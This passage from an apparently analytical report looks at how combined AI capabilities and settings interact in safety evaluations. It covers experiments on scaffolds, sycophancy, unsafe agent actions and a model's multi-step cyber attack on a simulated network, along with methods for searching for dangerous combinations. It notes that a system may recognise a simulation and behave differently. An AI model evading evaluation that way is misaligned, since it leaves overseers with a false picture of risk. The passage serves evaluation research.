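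The results also suggest that interactions among three or more changes matter here. Sengupta trained the baseline with everything off, which is not one of the 16 combinations, and found that adding the gate to it lowered the loss by 0.019. If only main effects and two-factor interactions existed, the first set of runs would imply a solo effect of about +0.001 for the gate. The gap is roughly four standard errors (own calculations). Here the solo test finds an effect that the average over combinations hides, which is the reverse of the usual worry about one-at-a-time testing.

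#### A noise estimate that assumed sparsity

The first set of 16 runs had no repeats. A model with 16 coefficients fits 16 responses exactly, so nothing is left over from which to estimate noise. Sengupta first used a method that Russell Lenth published in 1989, which assumes that most effects are inactive and treats the typical effect as noise. It works as follows, with the numbers from the first set of runs (own calculations, which reproduce the published result):

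1. Take the median size of the 15 effects, 0.0094, and multiply it by 1.5 to get 0.0141. If all the effects were noise, this would be close to their standard error.
2. Discard every effect larger than 2.5 times that value, or 0.035. This removes E, M and H.
3. Take the median of the remaining 12 effects, 0.0068, and multiply it by 1.5 again. The estimated standard error is 0.0102.

Repeated runs gave a standard error of about 0.0018 for the same effects, so Lenth's method overstated the noise about sixfold. Seven of the 12 effects it kept were probably real (S and the six interactions outside the margin), so the median fell among real effects and the method counted them as noise.

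With the inflated estimate, only E, M and H stood out, so the effects looked sparse, with no interactions. With repeated runs, ten of the 15 effects are active. A method that assumes effects are sparse can therefore make them look sparse when they are not. Sengupta does not conclude that Lenth's method generally fails, and the method probably suits experiments with many factors, most of them irrelevant. A high share of active effects was to be expected here, because all five changes had already been published as improvements. But an evaluator who runs each combination of capabilities only once, to save money, would have to rely on a method like this.

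### Prompt constraints that are harmless one at a time

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the pattern that worries evaluators, although it measured accuracy, not harm. The researchers gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems and varied three features of the prompt, each at three levels: how structured the output had to be, what persona the model was assigned (such as an expert developer), and how urgent the task was said to be.

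Jadhav and colleagues compared each triple combination with a prediction made by adding up the three solo effects. In the older GPT-4o family, the combinations scored 3 to 12 percentage points below this prediction, and they report that constraints that were neutral or even helpful alone could together cause a large loss. The GPT-4.1 family did not show this problem. For o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, structured formats improved performance.

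The largest shortfall, 12.2 points, is 20 of the 164 problems. It is the most extreme of 40 comparisons (eight triple combinations in five models), so it probably overstates the typical shortfall (own calculations). Jadhav and colleagues call the shortfall a three-way interaction, but they subtract only the solo effects, so it also includes any two-factor interactions and could come entirely from one pair that combines badly. The result still shows that solo effects can predict a combination poorly in one family of models and well in another.

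### Scaffolds and safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured safety directly in 60,112 evaluations of six leading models. Four sets of tests covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and whether the models refuse the right requests. The models answered either without a scaffold or through one of three. In the *ReAct* scaffold, a model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the *multi-agent* scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. In the *map-reduce* scaffold, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers.

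Pooled over all the tests, the share of safe answers was 75.9% without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The separate tests give a different picture of the last two. The table shows the change from direct answers in percentage points:

| Test | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Truthfulness | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +2.1 | +0.2 |
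| Refusal | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All tests pooled | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The multi-agent column is a real example of how cancellation can cause a screen on main effects to miss an active factor. Gringras had decided in advance to treat a pooled change of less than 2 points as no change, and the critic's pooled change is within that limit. An evaluator who looked only at the pooled score would drop the critic as inactive, although it lowers the bias score by 7.6 points.

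Results on the bias test suggest that the critic made the models more cautious in general, even when caution was wrong. It raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions that the passage does not settle, where the model should say so, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that the passage does answer. A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. With aggressive instructions to check for bias, the models answered "unknown" to 31.6% of the questions that had an answer, compared with 9.4% when they answered directly. The extra calls to the model do not seem to be the cause, because Gringras found that the same number of calls with minimal instructions changed accuracy on the bias test by less than 4 points in every model.

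Gringras also compared how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explains. The choice of scaffold explains 0.5%, and the interaction between scaffold and benchmark explains 1.5%, about 3.2 times as much before rounding. This ratio overstates the breach of effect hierarchy, because four scaffolds can differ from one another in three independent ways, while four scaffolds and four benchmarks can interact in nine. Per independent comparison, the interaction explains only about 6% more than the main effect of scaffold (own calculation). Under effect hierarchy, one would expect it to explain clearly less.

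#### Opposite effects on two models

The average can also hide differences between models. Map-reduce changed the pooled sycophancy score by less than half a point, but the five models with valid data behaved very differently. The table shows how often each one resisted agreeing with the user:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
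| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Switching from probabilities to log-odds makes some interactions disappear, but it can't remove this one, because no scale that keeps the scores in order can turn a decrease into an increase. The scaffold also narrowed the range of the models' scores from 38 points to 16 (own calculation).

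Part of what Gringras measured comes from the tests rather than the models. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually failed to pass the answer options to the steps that worked on the parts. When Gringras restored the options for a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, four of the five models tested regained 40% to 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, regained nothing. That check did not include sycophancy, for which there is only a correlation. Models agreed with the user more often when their sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, and Opus 4.6 wrote such sub-questions about twice as often as Llama 4.

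Developers might well use these scaffolds, so the results matter in practice whatever their cause. An evaluator who tests one model with a scaffold, or one scaffold with several models, can't assume that the result carries over to another pair of model and scaffold.

### Safety facts and available actions

In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of interactions, with two levels for each factor and everything else held fixed. They wrote 300 pairs of scenarios in which an AI agent is about to take an action. The scenarios in each pair differ only in one fact that determines whether the action is safe, such as whether a policy permits a file transfer. They measured the model's *sensitivity*, which is how much more often it takes the action when the action is safe than when it is unsafe.

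One factor was framing. The prompt either presented the moment as a checkpoint, where the model only had to decide, or let the model continue naturally with its task. The other was the choice of actions, which was either limited to the proposed action and stopping or left open. For the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the sensitivities in percentage points were:

| | Proposed action or stop | Any action |
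|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 41.1 | 32.8 |
| Natural continuation | 42.1 | 9.7 |

Starting from the top left, natural framing alone barely changes sensitivity, and opening up the choice of actions alone lowers it by 8.3 points. If the two effects added up, sensitivity would be 33.8, but it is 9.7 (own calculations). Among the results of these five experiments, this comes closest to a combination that is worse for safety than its parts suggest. It also occurs in the setting most like ordinary use, where an agent carries on with its work and can do whatever its tools allow.

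Chen and colleagues report the interaction as the full difference between two conditional effects. The table halves it to match the definition used for main effects elsewhere (own calculations):

| Model | Main effect of checkpoint framing | Main effect of limiting actions | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +13.1 | +6.1 |
| Mistral | +10.9 | −4.3 | +14.0 |
| Gemma | +16.4 | −6.3 | +9.5 |
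| GLM | +29.3 | +3.7 | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | +11.1 | +20.4 | −12.1 |
| MiniMax | +8.4 | −0.4 | +8.1 |

Effect hierarchy fits these results poorly, because the interaction, even after halving, is larger than at least one main effect in every model except Qwen, and larger than both in Mistral.

The MiniMax results violate strong heredity. The main effect of limiting the actions is indistinguishable from zero, because the limit raises sensitivity by about 8 points under checkpoint framing and lowers it by about 8 under natural framing (own calculation). Hao and Zhang considered exact cancellation too special to be representative, but this experiment produced a near-cancellation without being designed to. Six models are too few to say how common cancellation is.

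The models chose one of the extra actions in only 111 of 43,200 responses, yet having those actions available changed how often they took the unsafe action. This weakens the argument that an added capability is harmless because a system can leave it unused, at least for harms that depend on what a system tends to do.

The experiment recorded only the model's first response, before any tool ran, so it does not show what would have happened over a whole task. The checkpoint framing also combined several cues, including that no further steps would follow, and any of them could have caused its effect.

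### An experiment with few interactions

Not every experiment finds large interactions. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split each of 190 harmful requests into two parts, the kind of help requested and the harmful activity. They left each part in English or translated it into Chinese or Spanish, giving nine versions of each request, and measured how often models refused.

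For the two main models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, this gave eight possible interactions, one for each combination of a model and a pair of translated languages. Only one remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In DeepSeek, translating both parts into Spanish reduced refusals by less than the separate effects would predict. Translating the activity into Spanish had a clear main effect in DeepSeek, but translating the kind of help did not, so this interaction satisfies weak but not strong heredity.

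The absence of other significant interactions is limited evidence that none exist. The two models refused about 96% and 97% of the requests in English, which left little room for refusals to rise. The 95% interval for the one significant interaction is nearly six points wide, so the experiment could easily have missed interactions of two or three points (own calculation). Still, none of the measured interactions was close in size to the 24-point difference in DeepSeek's responses to framing and available actions.

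#### How many interactions lacked an active parent?

Three of the experiments report main effects and two-factor interactions in enough detail to count both. For *SameFact*, the table treats the six interactions as active, along with every main effect except the one near zero. This classification is this report's own reading of the published results.

| Experiment | Active interactions | With both parents active | With one | With neither | Pairs with no active parent |
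|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training changes | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Framing and actions | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Translated parts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 8 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 2 of 24 |

Five of the 13 interactions (38%) break strong heredity, compared with roughly a third in the surveys of industrial experiments. AI systems therefore do not look very different in this small, mixed sample. In three experiments, a second stage that kept only factors with main effects would have dropped a factor that matters.

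None of the 13 breaks weak heredity, but only two of the 24 pairs had no active parent and so could have broken it. The experimenters chose factors they expected to matter, and most did. A long list of unremarkable capabilities would contain many more pairs with no active parent, and these experiments give almost no information about such pairs.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known recent case of a capability that depends on many skills comes from a test of a finished model, not from a factorial experiment. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. Capture-the-flag challenges are short security puzzles that test specific skills in isolation. A *cyber range* is a simulation of a whole network that takes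 many steps in sequence to attack.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, doing so in three of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

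The puzzle scores do not predict the result on the range. If each step succeeded 73% of the time, independently and without retries, a model would finish all 32 steps about once in 24,000 attempts (own calculation). The actual rate was about three in ten, presumably because most steps are easier than an expert puzzle and because a model can retry after a failure. Multiplying the scores for separate skills would have understated the risk in this case.

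A small difference in reliability may explain the gap between the two models, if each step succeeds with the same probability and an attempt ends at the first failure (own calculations).

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 95.3% | 16 | 21% |
| 97.6% | 22 | 46% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

In this simple model, halving the failure rate per step from 4.7% to 2.4% raises the average from 16 steps to 22 and more than doubles the chance of finishing. With only ten attempts each, the observed three completions and zero completions are compatible with the model. Real steps differ in difficulty, so the success rates are only illustrative, but the model shows how a modest, general improvement can look like a sudden new ability.

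#### Weak parts or strong general skills?

Mythos Preview was already strong on the hardest single-skill puzzles, so it is not a good example of weak capabilities that become dangerous together. A good example would score low on the separate skills and high on the whole attack. An evaluator who tested Mythos Preview only on those puzzles would still have seen a reason for concern.

The case fits better with strong general skills that hazard lists leave out. Those lists already included cyber-offence, but a long attack also requires a model to keep to a plan and to notice and recover from failures over many hours. The frameworks that METR compared have no separate domain for such skills.

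The tests can't show whether the gain in cyber ability came from planning, coding or the two together, because Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 differ in many ways. Finding out would require versions of one model that differ only in those skills.

A long sequence of steps also makes it hard to tell which skill a model lacks. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, which focused on industrial control systems. The AI Security Institute notes that this does not show the model is bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary computer networks. A whole-task test measures the combination directly, but when the model fails early, the test provides little evidence about the later skills. The model may already have those skills, which could become apparent if a person did the early steps for it or if the next model were slightly better at them.

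The results on the ranges also depend on conditions that the evaluators kept the same in every run. The models could process up to 100 million tokens, or units of text, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks to which an attacker already has access. These runs did not test how the model's skills would combine with a higher token limit or hold up against active defences.

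## How can evaluators search for dangerous combinations without assuming heredity?

A test of a whole task can show that a combination of capabilities is dangerous, but not which capabilities the danger depends on. To compare ways of finding out, suppose an evaluator can switch each of 20 capabilities on or off. Harm occurs whenever two or three particular capabilities are all on, and never otherwise. The evaluator doesn't know which ones. There are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples, so testing each separately would take 1,330 runs (own calculation).

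Estimating every effect also takes many runs. According to Woods and Lewis, a model with $d$ factors and all their two-factor interactions has $1 + d(d+1)/2$ coefficients. For 20 capabilities that is 211, so the experiment needs at least 211 runs. Adding the three-factor interactions raises the minimum to 1,351 (own calculations). But an evaluator who only wants to find the hazardous set does not need all these estimates and can use far fewer runs.

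### Covering arrays

Software testers have a similar problem, because a program may fail only when several settings coincide. One of their tools is the *covering array*, a list of test runs in which every group of $t$ factors appears in every possible combination of settings at least once. The number $t$ is the *strength* of the array. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example of strength two for four factors:

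| Run | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off | On |
| 5 | On | On | On | Off |

The five runs include all four settings of every pair of columns (both off, both on, and each one on without the other). Testing every combination of the four factors would take 16 runs.

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes a construction that works for any number of factors. For 20 capabilities it takes eight runs, the first with everything off. Each capability is on in four of the other seven runs, and no two capabilities have the same four. Any two capabilities are on together at least once, because two groups of four runs out of seven must overlap. Each is also on at least once without the other, because their groups differ. There are 35 ways to choose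 four runs out of seven, so eight runs are enough for up to 35 capabilities.

Seven runs are enough for at most 15 capabilities, so eight is the minimum for 20 (own calculation from the formula given by Lawrence and colleagues). *Covering arrays*, in the documentation for the mathematics program SageMath, includes a check of an eight-run array for 20 factors.

If the hazardous set is a pair, at least one of the eight runs must cause harm, whether or not heredity holds and whatever the size of the main effects. However, the evaluator learns little about which pair is responsible. A harmful run has about 11 capabilities on, which form 55 pairs. Comparing it with the safe runs rules out many of these, but the 190 possible pairs can produce at most 63 different patterns of harm across the eight runs, so several pairs must produce identical results (own calculations).

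A covering array also differs from the balanced screening designs described earlier. NIST (2016) contrasts it with an *orthogonal array*, in which all the combinations occur equally often. That balance lets an analyst estimate main effects by comparing averages. The 24-run screen of 20 capabilities has this balance, so both capabilities in any pair are on together in six runs. An evaluator who looks at its individual runs as well as the averages is already using it as a covering array for pairs.

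#### Larger combinations

To be sure of including every triple, the evaluator needs an array of strength three. The table that Lawrence and colleagues published stops at 13 factors for this strength, where the minimum is 15 or 16 runs. The evaluator can build an array for 20 capabilities from two smaller ones in the table: a 12-run array that covers all triples of ten capabilities and a six-run array that covers all pairs of ten. The first ten capabilities follow the 12-run array and then the six-run array. Each of the other ten is paired with a different one of the first ten, and has the same setting as its partner in the first 12 runs and the opposite setting in the last six. The resulting 18 runs contain all eight combinations of settings for every triple (own derivation).

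No array can do this in fewer than 16 runs. The runs with capability A on must cover every pair of the other 19 capabilities, and the runs with A off must do the same. Each set needs at least eight runs (own calculation from an inequality in the survey).

The cost rises much faster with the size of the combination than with the length of the list. These are the minimum numbers of runs for 12 capabilities, with a range where the exact minimum was unknown in 2011:

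| Strength | Minimum runs for 12 capabilities |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 48–64 |
| 6 | 96–128 |

Raising the strength by one at least doubles the number of possible settings for a group, and each setting needs a separate run. Covering groups of ten would take at least 1,024 runs, however short the list of capabilities (own calculation). But for a fixed strength, the minimum number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of capabilities. For triples, Sloane (1993) gives upper and lower bounds on this growth that differ by a factor of about 2.4. For pairs, 18 runs would be enough for 24,310 capabilities (own calculations).

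### Starting with everything on

If the hazard is monotone, meaning that adding a capability never removes the harm, the evaluator can detect it in a single run with all 20 capabilities switched on. That run includes every hazardous combination of any size, so if it is safe, every smaller combination is safe too.

If the run is harmful, the simplest way to find the cause is to switch off one capability at a time and leave the other 19 on. Harm stops only when the missing capability belongs to the hazardous set. If there is just one such set, 20 removals identify all its members, whether it has two or twelve.

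Repeated halving is faster when the dangerous set is small. For example, capabilities 4, 11 and 17 in a list of 20 might be dangerous together. The evaluator uses halving to find how far down the list capabilities must be switched on, starting from 1, before harm appears. This identifies 17. The evaluator then keeps 17 on and searches the earlier capabilities in the same way, finding 11 and then 4.

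| Kept on throughout | Also on in each test, with the result | Member found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1–10 safe, 1–15 safe, 1–18 harm, 1–16 safe, 1–17 harm | 17 |
| 17 | 1–8 safe, 1–12 harm, 1–10 safe, 1–11 harm | 11 |
| 11 and 17 | 1–5 harm, 1–2 safe, 1–3 safe, 1–4 harm | 4 |

This takes 13 tests after the all-on run. With well-chosen splits, no set of two or three would require more than 13, even if the evaluator does not know the set's size (own derivation). No method could guarantee success with fewer than 11 tests, because ten yes-or-no results can distinguish only 1,024 possibilities and there are 1,330 pairs and triples (own calculation).

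Monotonicity lets evaluators search with fewer runs. When a run with ten capabilities on is safe, it rules out danger from all 45 pairs and 120 triples of those capabilities (own calculation). The search doesn't assume heredity, because the evaluator never asks whether a capability has an effect on its own.

#### When there are two hazardous sets

Removing one capability at a time fails if the list contains more than one hazardous set. Suppose that A and B are dangerous together, and so are C and D. Removing A leaves C and D in place, and removing C leaves A and B. The harm continues after each of the 20 removals, but an evaluator would be wrong to conclude that no capability matters. The yeast geneticists had the same difficulty with pairs of genes that can do each other's job, because losing either one has no visible effect.

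If the hazardous sets overlap, removing one capability at a time gives a partial answer. If the sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, only removing A stops the harm. In general, this method finds only the capabilities that belong to every hazardous set, and there may be none (own derivation).

Halving still works in these cases, but it finds only one hazardous set. After finding {A, B}, the evaluator can check for others with two more runs, one with everything on except A and one with everything on except B. If both runs are safe, every hazardous set contains both A and B, so there is no separate set to find. If either run is harmful, halving within that run will find another set.

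This check takes many runs when there are many sets, so showing that a list of dangerous combinations is complete is much harder than finding one of them. With five separate pairs, the evaluator has to test every way of leaving out one member of each pair to confirm that nothing else is dangerous, which takes 32 runs. With ten separate pairs, it takes 1,024 (own calculations).

### Including pairs in the first stage

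An evaluator who doesn't trust monotonicity, or who wants to know how large the effects are, can use statistical screening but look for interactions from the start. Draguljić and colleagues recommend this approach and compared two ways of doing it in simulations with up to 20 factors. With 20 factors, there are 210 main effects and two-factor interactions in total.

Evaluators can use a *supersaturated* design, which has fewer runs than effects to estimate. One such design used 94 runs for 20 factors, which have 210 effects if we count main effects and pairwise interactions. No analysis can estimate 210 effects separately from 94 results, so the analyst looks for a small number of effects that explain the results well. This approach doesn't assume heredity, but it relies more heavily on sparsity because it works only if few effects are active.

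The other way is *group screening*. The experimenter divides the 20 factors into five groups of four, switches each group on or off as a unit, and runs 16 of the 32 possible combinations of groups. If a group has a main effect or takes part in an interaction, the experimenter varies its members individually in a second stage.

Draguljić and colleagues got the best overall results when they combined group screening with a method that first selects a few promising effects and then re-estimates them. The advantage was small, and every approach found main effects more reliably than interactions. The researchers suggest this is because they assumed the direction of each main effect was known but gave interactions random signs. An evaluator of AI systems may not know the direction of even the main effects.

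How well a supersaturated design works also depends on which columns the active factors happen to occupy. In one example with 23 factors and 14 runs, the analysis found an average of 4.95 of the five active factors when they were in certain columns, but only 1.24 when they were in others. Evaluators don't know in advance which capabilities are active, so they can't deliberately assign them to the good columns.

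#### How group screening handles the hazardous set

If the set is a pair and its members are in different groups, each group has a main effect of 0.5 in the first stage. The eight capabilities in those groups have 36 effects (8 main effects and 28 two-factor interactions). Draguljić and colleagues used five more runs than effects in their second stage, which would mean 41 runs here and 57 across both stages. If both members are in the same group, the total is 31 runs (own calculations).

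A hazardous triple takes more runs to find. Suppose its members are in groups 1, 2 and 3. The 16-run design cannot distinguish the interaction among these three groups from an interaction between groups 4 and 5, so groups 4 and 5 appear to interact even though they have no effect. All five groups therefore go through to the second stage, and the total rises to 135 runs (own derivation). Assuming heredity would have prevented this false alarm, because neither group 4 nor group 5 has a main effect.

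Grouping can also hide an interaction that has no active parents. If A and B are in the same group, they are always both on or both off, so the product of their settings is +1 in every run and their interaction can't be separated from the constant. With groups of four, two randomly chosen capabilities have a 16% chance of sharing a group (own calculation). Repeating the first stage with different groups would reduce this risk. The problem matters for effects that cancel, but not for the conjunctive pair, which gives its group a clear main effect.

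Recent methods have not removed the difficulty. Lejeune Herman and colleagues tested their adaptive system with up to 26 factors when looking for main effects, but with only eight when looking for interactions, and it still assumes strong heredity. Its 95% intervals for the sizes of active interactions were also too narrow, containing the true value only about 75% of the time.

### Priors that leave room for exceptions

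Chipman's relaxed priors are a compromise between assuming heredity and ignoring it, because they give even an interaction without active parents a small chance of being active. Draguljić and colleagues set the chance that a pair interacts at 0.005 if neither parent is active, 0.125 if one is and 0.25 if both are.

A few harmful results can quickly raise a low probability that a pair is dangerous. Suppose that a pair without active parents has a 0.5% prior probability of being dangerous, and that dangerous pairs cause harm in 20% of trials and other pairs in 1%. Two harmful results in five trials raise the probability to about 51%, and a third harmful result in the next trial raises it to about 95% (own calculations).

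The prior can change only if the evaluator tests the pair, so the prior also has to influence which runs the evaluator makes. In the two-stage screen of 20 capabilities, five survived the first stage and 15 did not, and the second stage left out 180 of the 190 pairs. Adding just five runs to this screen, which otherwise relies on heredity, would cover all 180. Each run would turn on one surviving capability and all 15 dropped ones. Every pair of dropped capabilities would then appear in all five runs, and every pair of one surviving and one dropped capability would appear in one run (own derivation). If the hazard is monotone and all five runs are safe, none of the omitted pairs is dangerous. If a surviving capability causes harm by itself, the evaluator would have to compare the run that includes it with a run in which only that capability is on.

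Relaxed priors don't make a weak experiment informative. In the most difficult simulations by Draguljić and colleagues, with large inactive effects or small active ones, the Bayesian methods lost more accuracy than the others. One Bayesian version, which collected effects from all the most probable models, classified most of the 210 effects as active. With 94 runs, many models may fit the results about equally well, and the choice among them then depends heavily on the prior.

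### Patterns that give few clues

The fast searches work because testing some combinations gives evaluators information about the rest. A safe run rules out every combination it includes, and a main effect indicates which capabilities are worth combining. Some patterns of harm provide neither kind of information.

Suppose a harm occurs when an odd number of three particular capabilities are switched on. In a balanced experiment with 20 capabilities, all 20 main effects and all 190 two-factor interactions are zero, and only one of the 1,140 three-factor interactions is active. A search that starts from lower-order effects finds none, so the analyst must examine every triple. Halving also fails, because the harm can persist after half of the capabilities are switched off even when only one of the three is still on.

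The analyst can use the same runs to examine all the triples, so the number of runs does not have to grow as fast as the number of candidates. But with 1,140 candidates, some inactive ones will look active by chance. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, the analyst must require an effect of about 4.1 standard errors instead of 2, which takes more than four times as many runs. The problem is more serious for larger sets, because there are 15,504 possible sets of five among 20 capabilities and about 75 million among 100 (own calculations).

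If a harm occurs when an odd number of four capabilities are on, testing each capability alone will reveal it, because one is an odd number. The averages hide this pattern, as they do for a harm that occurs when exactly one of two capabilities is on, which solo runs also reveal. If the harm occurs when an even number of the four are on, it already appears in the run with all four off (own derivation).

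#### Capabilities that suppress a harm

A more plausible difficulty is that one capability may prevent a harm that others would cause. If A and B are dangerous together but C stops the harm, every run that includes C is safe, including the run with all capabilities on. The experiments on safety facts and available actions give some reason to take this seriously, because actions that the models almost never chose still changed how often they took the unsafe action.

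To find this hazard, the evaluator needs a run with A and B on and C off. The 18-run array of strength three contains such a run for every choice of A, B and C. Choosing settings at random is simpler but less reliable. Each random run has a one-in-eight chance of including the required setting, so 18 of them would miss it about 9% of the time (own calculation).

The number of runs needed grows with each additional condition. Finding a harm that needs three capabilities on and three others off requires an array of strength six, which needs at least 64 runs and, for as few as 12 capabilities, between 96 and 128. If all six conditions are necessary, a run that meets five of them looks as safe as one that meets none, so an evaluator can't tell from a safe run how close it is to the harmful combination.

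### Choosing combinations by mechanism

Evaluators can use *threat modelling* to choose which combinations of the 20 capabilities to test. An analyst starts from a harm, works out the steps that would lead to it, and lists the capabilities each step requires. The evaluator then tests those capabilities together. Google DeepMind's search for minimal sets of capabilities is an example.

This can be very efficient when the analysts understand the harm. Suppose they name 13 of the 1,330 possible pairs and triples, and there is a 50% chance the hazardous set is among them. Each named set is then about 100 times as likely to be the hazardous one as each set they left out (own calculation). The evaluator could test the 13 sets in 13 runs, each with a realistic task that requires every member of the set.

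Threat modelling also helps evaluators choose what to measure, which no experimental design can do for them. An all-on run reveals a harm only if the task gives the system an opportunity to cause it and the evaluator would notice. In a threat model, analysts can include contributions that are not on the list of switches, such as a user's own skills.

In the same example, though, there is a 50% chance that the analysts missed the hazardous set, and more tests of the 13 named sets would not reduce that risk. The omissions are also unlikely to be random, because analysts tend to draw on known incidents and on capabilities that people already regard as dangerous. They are therefore most likely to overlook combinations of capabilities that look ordinary. Asking a second team helps less if its members have read the same literature.

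For this reason, it makes sense to use threat models to choose the tasks and a systematic design to choose the settings. An evaluator with ten tasks, each representing a different harm, could run every task with everything on and then with the eight settings of the pair array, for a total of 90 combinations of task and setting (own calculation). This would cover pairs that nobody had thought of, but only for the ten harms already identified.

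### Difficulties with real AI systems

The calculations so far assume that a complete hazardous set always causes harm. But AI systems vary from one attempt to the next, so one safe run is weak evidence of safety. The table shows how many trials are needed for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, if only one setting in the array completes the set and harm never occurs otherwise (own calculations).

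| Method | Settings | Trials if a complete set causes harm 10% of the time | Trials if it causes harm 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 1 | 29 | 299 |
| Array for pairs | 8 | 232 | 2,392 |
| Array for triples | 18 | 522 | 5,382 |
| Every pair and triple separately | 1,330 | 38,570 | 397,670 |

Halving is especially sensitive to this problem, because each step depends on the earlier ones. In the example with capabilities 4, 11 and 17, seven of the 14 runs (including the all-on run) contain the whole set. If the evaluator has a 5% chance of missing the harm in each of them, the chance of at least one miss is 30%, and a single miss sends the search in the wrong direction. If the whole set causes harm in 10% of trials, reducing that risk to 5% takes up to 47 trials per setting. The search then takes about 400 trials, if the evaluator stops testing a setting as soon as it causes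 harm (own calculations).

If harm sometimes occurs without the hazardous set, one harmful result is not enough evidence either. Distinguishing a harm rate of 20% from one of 10% takes about 200 trials of each setting, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fourteen settings would take about 2,800 trials (own calculations).

Poor instructions, a badly designed tool or too little time can also make a capability look weaker than it would be for a determined user. These shortfalls multiply when a harm requires several capabilities. Suppose that a skilled user would succeed in 10% of attempts at a harm that requires three capabilities. If the evaluator gets each capability to work only 70% as often as that user would, independently of the others, the measured rate falls to 3.4%, and the evaluator needs 86 trials instead of 29 to have the same chance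 of seeing the harm (own calculations).

Evaluators can't let serious harms occur, so they use simulated networks, invented companies, or tasks that resemble part of the real one. Each substitute leaves something out, and a combination may depend on the missing part. If the simulation has no people, a harm that requires deceiving an employee will look impossible in every setting, including the one with everything turned on. The system may also recognise the simulation and behave differently. In either case, the run with everything turned on appears safe, so the evaluator never searches for a cause.

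Finally, evaluators can switch on only the capabilities the model already has. A safe run with all 20 switched on covers every combination of them, but only at the model's present level of skill. Evaluators can look ahead to some extent by having a person or a more capable specialised system do the steps the model fails, and checking whether the model can do the rest. If it can, the combination needs only one improvement to become dangerous, and the evaluators know which capability to watch.
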